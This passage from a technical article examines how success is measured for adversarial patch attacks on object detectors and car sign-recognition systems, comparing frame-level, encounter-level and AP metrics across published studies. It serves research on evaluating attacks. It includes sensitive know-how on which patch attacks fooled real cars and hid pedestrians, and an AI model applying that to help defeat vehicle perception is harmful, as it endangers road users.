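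The zeros do not prove that these attacks are harmless. With no violations in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The simulation also deletes each detection independently, which breaks up the long streaks of misses that a real video may contain. Long streaks defeat a tracker, so this method probably makes the attacks look weaker than they are.

Wang and colleagues then designed patches to account for the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign. They report that this raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since the rate for the earlier attacks was zero. So attacks on a detector can affect the whole system, but the frame-level ASR poorly predicted which ones would.

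### Cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks on four car models from top-selling brands in the United States. These cars' sign recognition systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object less than three seconds after last detecting it.

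This memory changes what a successful attack has to do. To keep a sign off the driver's display, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. A fabrication attack only has to work once. If there are n such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then

encounter-level hiding ASR = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

encounter-level fabrication ASR = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

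Suppose an encounter consists of 20 independent moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment keeps the sign hidden for the whole encounter only 12% of the time, while a fabrication attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign at least once in 88% of encounters.

Real moments aren't independent, and when their results tend to agree, both rates move closer to the frame rate. Whether or not moments are independent, a sign can't stay hidden for a whole approach more often than it stays hidden at the moment when the attack is weakest. The RP2 sign had a frame-level ASR of 71.2% against YOLOv2, but the detector found the sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the sign could stay hidden throughout at most about 10% of approaches.

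Wang and colleagues devised new success measures that account for the memory and applied them to existing attacks. Some attacks with frame-level success rates of roughly 50% to 90% scored 6.6% or less on the new measures, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. One design improvement that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about one.

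In the tests on real cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, training model and car had no effect. The paper reports this as an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures have different units. The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked (2 of 30). An attack that worked in half the frames against every car would score 50% if frames were counted, but possibly zero if combinations were counted.

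The cars also ran unknown models, so the attackers had to design their patterns on public ones. Some of the 28 failures may be due to that rather than to sign memory, and the road tests can't separate the two causes. In one of the two combinations that worked, the attack succeeded every time, although the original paper had reported less than 20% against unfamiliar models, so a low per-frame success rate on one detector doesn't guarantee that a particular car is safe.

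### Replacing the frame rate with an average score

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises frame-level ASR for a different reason. It argues that success rates from video can't be used to compare patches fairly, because the person's pose and clothing, the lighting, and the position, size and angle of the patch all change between recordings. For example, if one patch hides its wearer in 60% of frames and another in 50%, the second wearer may have turned away more often.

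The paper's alternative keeps all of these fixed. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, the researchers placed a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and displayed the patches on it one after another. They repeated this at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at a range of horizontal and vertical angles. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest detection score from each frame. A blank screen and a patch of random noise served as controls.

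Most of the gain in fairness comes from the cut-outs and the screen, because an ASR computed from the same frames would have been just as comparable across patches at any given γ. The average score removes the need to choose γ, but like any mean confidence it can't show how many detections fell below a system's threshold. It also ignores the order of the frames.

Because the set-up uses a screen and cardboard, it leaves out some physical effects, such as printing errors, walking and creasing. The paper also describes tests on real people, in which both its own patch and the one by Thys and colleagues failed under most changes of position and rotation. According to the paper, the scores of matching frames from those tests can't be compared directly, because the people only approximately repeated their movements.

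### The case for frame rates

Per-frame success rates are still useful, in part because full-system tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Wang and colleagues used a simulator in 2023 because tests on real roads were expensive and slow, raised safety concerns and covered a limited range of conditions. Filming a sign from a car and running the video through a detector takes an afternoon, and other researchers can later run the same video through a newer detector.

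A per-frame success rate also measures the detector alone. When a car stops at an attacked sign, the detector may have detected the sign despite the attack, or the tracker may have compensated for missed detections. A developer who wants to improve the detector needs to know which. Tests of a closed commercial system can't show this, and their results may change with the next software update. Eykholt and colleagues said they had tested only the detector, and they left the effect on a full control system as an open question. They saw attacks that work on current detectors as a key step towards understanding how vulnerable detectors are in general. They also expected a real system to act on its majority prediction. Under that rule, their attack on YOLOv2 would have succeeded in all four settings, but it would have failed in all four against a car that keeps a sign in memory after one detection.

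System tests also need per-frame detection rates as input. The driving simulation needed a rate for each distance, which a single pooled percentage cannot provide. Anyone with those rates can repeat the simulation with a different tracker or braking distance. If researchers published the result for every frame in order, with the distance to the object, others could replace the simulator's random deletions with the real sequences of missed detections.

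## What happens when results from different papers are compared

Later papers often use the cardboard patch that Thys and colleagues designed in 2019 as a baseline, usually calling it AdvPatch. In the original digital test, it hid 73.5% of people from YOLOv2. Xu and colleagues report a success rate of only 18% when the patch was on a T-shirt. The table shows what these and other published figures measure. A dash means the setting doesn't apply or the researchers don't report it with the result.

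| Paper | Pattern and carrier | Event or measure | Unit | γ | τ | Reference boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Original, pasted into photographs | Person missed | Person | 0.4 | – | Detector's clean output | 73.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, digital | Re-made, pasted onto shirts in videos | Wearer missed and person in normal clothes found | Frame | 0.7 | – | – | 24% |
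| Xu and colleagues, physical | Re-made, printed on a T-shirt | Wearer missed | Frame | 0.7 | – | – | 18% |
| Hu and colleagues | Copied from the original paper, pasted into photographs | AP | Person | – | – | Detector's clean output at γ = 0.5 | 35.2% |
| Cao and colleagues, digital | Pasted into images from eight collections | Person missed | Person | – | 0.5 | Detector's clean output | 21.9% |
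| Cao and colleagues, physical | Printed on A4 paper, worn on the chest | Longest time undetected | One approach by car | – | – | – | 12 frames |
| Zheng and colleagues | New patches made by the same method, pasted into photographs | AP | Person | – | 0.5 | – | 33.9% |

The first five results are for YOLOv2. The last appears to be an average over 11 detectors. For the two AP figures, a lower number means a stronger attack.

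These papers didn't all test the same pattern. Xu and colleagues ran the original code on their own training videos and changed the patch's size to match their own design. Zheng and colleagues trained new patches against each of their detectors. Remaking the patch doesn't necessarily change the result much by itself. When Hu and colleagues remade it with the released code, YOLOv2's AP was 37.8%, compared with 35.2% for the copied pattern.

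### Metric, cloth, camera or detector

Xu and colleagues conclude that the patch becomes ineffective when someone wears it on a T-shirt instead of holding it on cardboard. That may be true, but the fall from 73.5% to 18% doesn't show it, because most of the fall happened in their digital test, before they printed anything.

The confidence threshold can't explain the drop to 24% either. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.7 makes it easier for a hiding attack to succeed, so the other changes must have lowered the patch's success rate by even more than the observed drop. The digital test also required the detector to find the person in normal clothes, but YOLOv2 found over 97% of such people at γ = 0.7 in the physical tests, so this condition probably lowered the success rate by only a few points.

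The remaining differences are the patch's size, its training videos, the test videos and its placement on a moving person's shirt. Xu and colleagues changed all of these together, so readers can't tell how much each one mattered. The further drop from 24% to 18% combines the effects of printing, the camera and new footage. The researchers could have isolated the effect of cloth by filming the same actors with the same remade patch on cardboard.

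On Faster R-CNN the published rates are even further apart. The printed T-shirt succeeded in 14% of frames, while Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) measured 86% for rendered clothes tiled with the patch, at an overlap threshold of τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.01 their rate was still 69%, so the threshold accounts for at most about 17 of the 72 points between the two papers. The rest could come from the tiling, the rendering, the camera angles or how the researchers made the patch.

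The ranking of the Thys patch against the T-shirt pattern that Xu and colleagues designed also changes from paper to paper:

| Test | Measure | Thys patch | T-shirt pattern | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, printed shirts, YOLOv2 | ASR | 18% | 57% | T-shirt pattern |
| Hu and colleagues, pasted patches, YOLOv2 | AP | 35.2% | 74.4% | Thys patch |
| Cao and colleagues, pasted patches, YOLOv2 | mAP | 76.3% | 74.9% | T-shirt pattern, narrowly |
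| Cao and colleagues, pasted patches, Faster R-CNN | mAP | 74.7% | 62.9% | T-shirt pattern |

The second and third rows use nearly the same measure, since both score the "person" class against YOLOv2's own output on clean images, but the AP under the Thys patch differs by 41 points. Hu and colleagues used the Inria collection of pedestrian photographs. They say the T-shirt pattern did poorly because it was trained on a different, private dataset. Cao and colleagues averaged over eight other collections, seven of them from driving, where pedestrians take up much less of the image.

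A control patch of random colours left an AP of 96.3% in the test by Hu and colleagues, and one of random noise left 81.7% in the test by Cao and colleagues. The Thys patch lowered AP by 61 points more than the control in Hu's test, but by only 5 points more in Cao's. If Cao's test had simply been harder for every patch, the control should have had less effect there too, but it had more. Small pedestrians may be easier for a detector to miss behind any patch, while the details of an adversarial pattern are harder to make out at that size.

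The two benchmarks from 2025 disagree just as sharply about the Thys method. Of the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues list, it gives the lowest AP when no defense is used, so it is the strongest. On YOLOv2, Cao and colleagues find the Thys patch the weakest of 14 designed patches by all three of their measures. The disagreement could come from differences in the images, the size of the patches or the detectors used for training. The choice of metric is an unlikely cause, because both papers report AP at τ = 0.5.

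Some comparisons within a paper change only one thing, and these are more informative:

- **Metric.** On the same Faster R-CNN images, Cao and colleagues measured an ASR of 24.4% and a PASR of 31.6% for the Thys patch. (PASR, the practical attack success rate, is the share of images in which no box touches at least one person.) On YOLOv2, both were 21.9%.
- **Part of the pattern in view.** Hu and colleagues tiled the Thys patch and pasted randomly chosen sections of the tiling onto people. YOLOv2's AP rose from 35.2% to 82.7%, so the attack lost most of its effect.
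- **Distance.** Their own patterned T-shirt had a threshold-averaged success rate (mASR) of 79.1% at 1.6 metres and 25.7% at 7 metres.
- **Detector.** Clothes that they designed against YOLOv2 had an mASR of 74.3% on that detector, 52.6% on YOLOv3 and zero on Faster R-CNN.

In these examples, the metric affects the results less than the physical conditions or the detector do, and the papers' results for the Thys patch would still differ even if they all used the same metric. For other attacks, though, changing γ or τ has shifted the results by more than 70 points.

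Results can also be similar by coincidence. The 18% from the T-shirt test and the 21.9% from the digital benchmark don't confirm each other, because they measure different things. The 18% is a share of video frames with a printed shirt, and the 21.9% is a share of people in photographs, where random noise alone reached 17.1%.

### Which papers report the same measure

Cao and colleagues list the measures used for nine earlier patch attacks:

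| Measures reported | Attacks |
|---|---|
| mAP only | AdvPatch, NAP, LAP, T-SEA, AdvART |
| mAP and ASR | AdvTexture, MVPatch, DePatch |
| ASR only | FDA |

Nine attacks make 36 possible pairs. Going by the names of the measures, 28 pairs share mAP, 6 share ASR, and 5 have no measure in common. Cao and colleagues add that the papers use mAP for digital tests and that several of them use ASR only for physical tests. A reader who wants to compare physical success rates is therefore limited to the 6 pairs that share ASR.

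Measures with the same name can still be calculated differently. The ASR listed for AdvTexture, the repeating pattern by Hu and colleagues, is an average over nine values of the threshold γ, so it can't be compared directly with a rate at one threshold. For the Thys patch, the list gives only mAP, but the original paper also reports recall at γ = 0.4, from which readers can calculate a hiding rate for comparison.

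### What common benchmarks have found

Nguyen and colleagues argue in their 2024 survey that published results alone don't allow a fair comparison of attacks. Papers differ in their metrics and detectors, in whether they use a full dataset, part of one or a private one, and in whether they attack every class or only some. Attacks that query the detector also differ in how many queries they are allowed. Re-running the attacks is hard because many researchers don't release their code, and the released code often needs incompatible software.

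The survey lists four earlier evaluations. Three measured mAP, and the fourth measured ASR and the false negative rate, which is one minus recall.

That fourth evaluation is *REAP* (Hingun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of patches on road signs. It digitally places patches on signs in real street photographs and adjusts them for position, angle and lighting. Existing patches failed on most of these images, although they had almost always succeeded in simpler tests. The metric probably explains little of this drop, because the tests differ mainly in how realistically the patch sits on the sign. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Hingun and colleagues did not check how closely their simulated images match real ones. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that simple digital tests overstate success than as a measurement of how often a real sticker would work.

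Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, built a common test for attacks that alter digital images without a patch. They use two measures, APloc and CSR, to separate errors in the position of boxes from errors in their labels. They also use LPIPS and L2 to measure how much each attack changes the image, because an attack that is allowed to change more has an unfair advantage.

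They found that modern attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, such as DINO. They apply the same measures to all the detectors, so this difference comes much more from the models than from the scoring. They also found that detectors became most robust when trained on a mix of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving boxes and changing labels, rather than on any single attack. The benchmark leaves out patches, so it can't show where the Thys patch ranks. Its practice of measuring how much an attack changes the image would still be useful for physical attacks, where the natural equivalent is the share of the object that the patch covers.

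### Which results can be converted

Readers can convert recall at a stated γ and τ exactly:

hiding ASR = 1 − recall

This is the rate over all the reference objects. To get the rate among people whom the detector finds without the attack, a reader also needs the clean recall, R₀. If R₁ is the recall under attack and is lower than R₀, the rate lies in this range:

1 − R₁/R₀ ≤ rate among people found before ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − R₁)/R₀

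With a clean recall of 90% and a recall of 30% under attack, the attack success rate among people detected without the attack is between 67% and 78%. It is 67% if everyone detected under attack was also detected without it.

An average over thresholds also gives a range. The hiding rate can't fall as γ rises, so in an mASR over the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the seven rates up to γ = 0.7 are no higher than the rate at 0.7. The other two are at most 1. Therefore

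9 × mASR ≤ 7 × ASR(0.7) + 2

ASR(0.7) ≥ (9 × mASR − 2) / 7

For the patterned T-shirt by Hu and colleagues, an mASR of 74.3% implies a success rate of at least 67% at γ = 0.7. (Their other figure for the T-shirt, 77.1%, matches the indoor result alone.) The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues succeeded in 57% of frames at that threshold, so averaging over thresholds can't fully explain the gap between the two papers. The gap still doesn't prove that one shirt is better, because Hu and colleagues filmed people turning slowly 2 metres from the camera, while Xu and colleagues filmed people walking.

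AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can't be converted into a success rate at a chosen threshold. Since AP can't exceed recall, an AP of 35.2% means that at most 64.8% of people go undetected at the evaluation's lowest cut-off, but the hiding rate at γ = 0.5 could still be anything from 0% to 100%. The Thys patch's AP of 35.2% is therefore compatible with its original hiding rate of 73.5%.

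A frame-level ASR can't be converted into an encounter rate without the order of the frames, and an encounter rate only loosely limits what the frame-level ASR could be. Cao and colleagues drove towards a pedestrian at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away, filming at 30 frames per second. That takes about 10 seconds, or 310 frames. The detector missed the person with the Thys patch for at most 12 frames in a row. If those were the only misses, the frame-level ASR was about 4%. If the detector found the person in just one frame after every 12 misses, it was about 92%.

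Cao and colleagues' own patch hid the person for at most 69 frames in a row, so it could have hidden them in anywhere from about 22% to 99% of all frames. It clearly hid the person for longer without a break, which matters more for a car about to brake, but it might not have hidden them in a larger share of frames.

### What researchers need to publish

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the detector's boxes instead of a converted score. Suppose a clip has six frames with one person in each, and the detector reports at most one "person" box per frame:

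| Frame | Score | IoU with the reference box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 4 | No box | – |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Anyone with this table can calculate all of the following:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ASR at γ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | 4/6 = 67% |
| ASR at γ = 0.4, τ = 0.5 | 3/6 = 50% |
| ASR at γ = 0.5, τ = 0.1 | 3/6 = 50% |
| ASR at γ = 0.3, τ = 0.1 | 1/6 = 17% |
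| mASR at τ = 0.5 | 59% |
| AP at τ = 0.5 | 60% |
| Longest run of misses at γ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | 4 frames |
| Person hidden for the whole clip at γ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | No |

A full release would contain the coordinates, class and score of every box in every frame, down to a very low score threshold. It would also include reference boxes drawn by people, the time and clip each frame belongs to, and who wore a patch. With the same records for clean and control footage, readers could also calculate conditional rates, at least for frames they can match. Distances to the object would let readers simulate a car's braking.

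Box lists are small. The physical test by Xu and colleagues has 928 frames, so even with 300 boxes in each, the list would have fewer than 280,000 rows, or roughly 10 megabytes of text. Box lists also contain no faces, so researchers who can't publish video of their volunteers could still release the lists.

Researchers can't tell from a list of final boxes what a different setting for non-maximum suppression would have done, and vision-language models may give no scores to list. The records also cover only the detector that produced them, so other researchers need the images themselves to test a new detector. Zheng and colleagues make this possible for digital attacks by releasing their patched images and code.

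New tests are necessary because old success rates don't carry over to current models. Liang and colleagues (2026) found that garments designed against older detectors had no effect on the models they tested. The Thys patch had already lost most of its effect on YOLOv4, an older detector, where Cao and colleagues measured an ASR of 14.3% for the patch and 13.1% for random noise. The patch's original 73.5% therefore greatly overstates its strength today. These results don't show that current detectors are safe from patches, because an attacker can design a new patch against the new model.

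### Different tasks need different metrics

A researcher might reply that a common metric would be a mistake. A burglar has to stay hidden from a camera in every frame, whereas a pedestrian is in danger if a car's detector misses them for a second or two at the wrong distance. A single metric would suit one of these cases badly, and researchers might design attacks to score well on it.

This is a good reason for papers to have different headline numbers. It doesn't justify leaving out γ, τ or the rule for counting trials, since readers need them for any task. It also doesn't justify comparing a new result with a baseline percentage taken from another paper. Xu and colleagues printed both patterns on the same style of shirt and scored them in the same way, so their 18% for the Thys patch can be compared with their 57%, but it isn't a general success rate for that patch.

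Researchers can also report a common metric beside a special one. Cao and colleagues published mAP and ASR alongside their PASR for every attack they compared, so readers who disagree with them about which boxes would make a car brake can still use the other two metrics.
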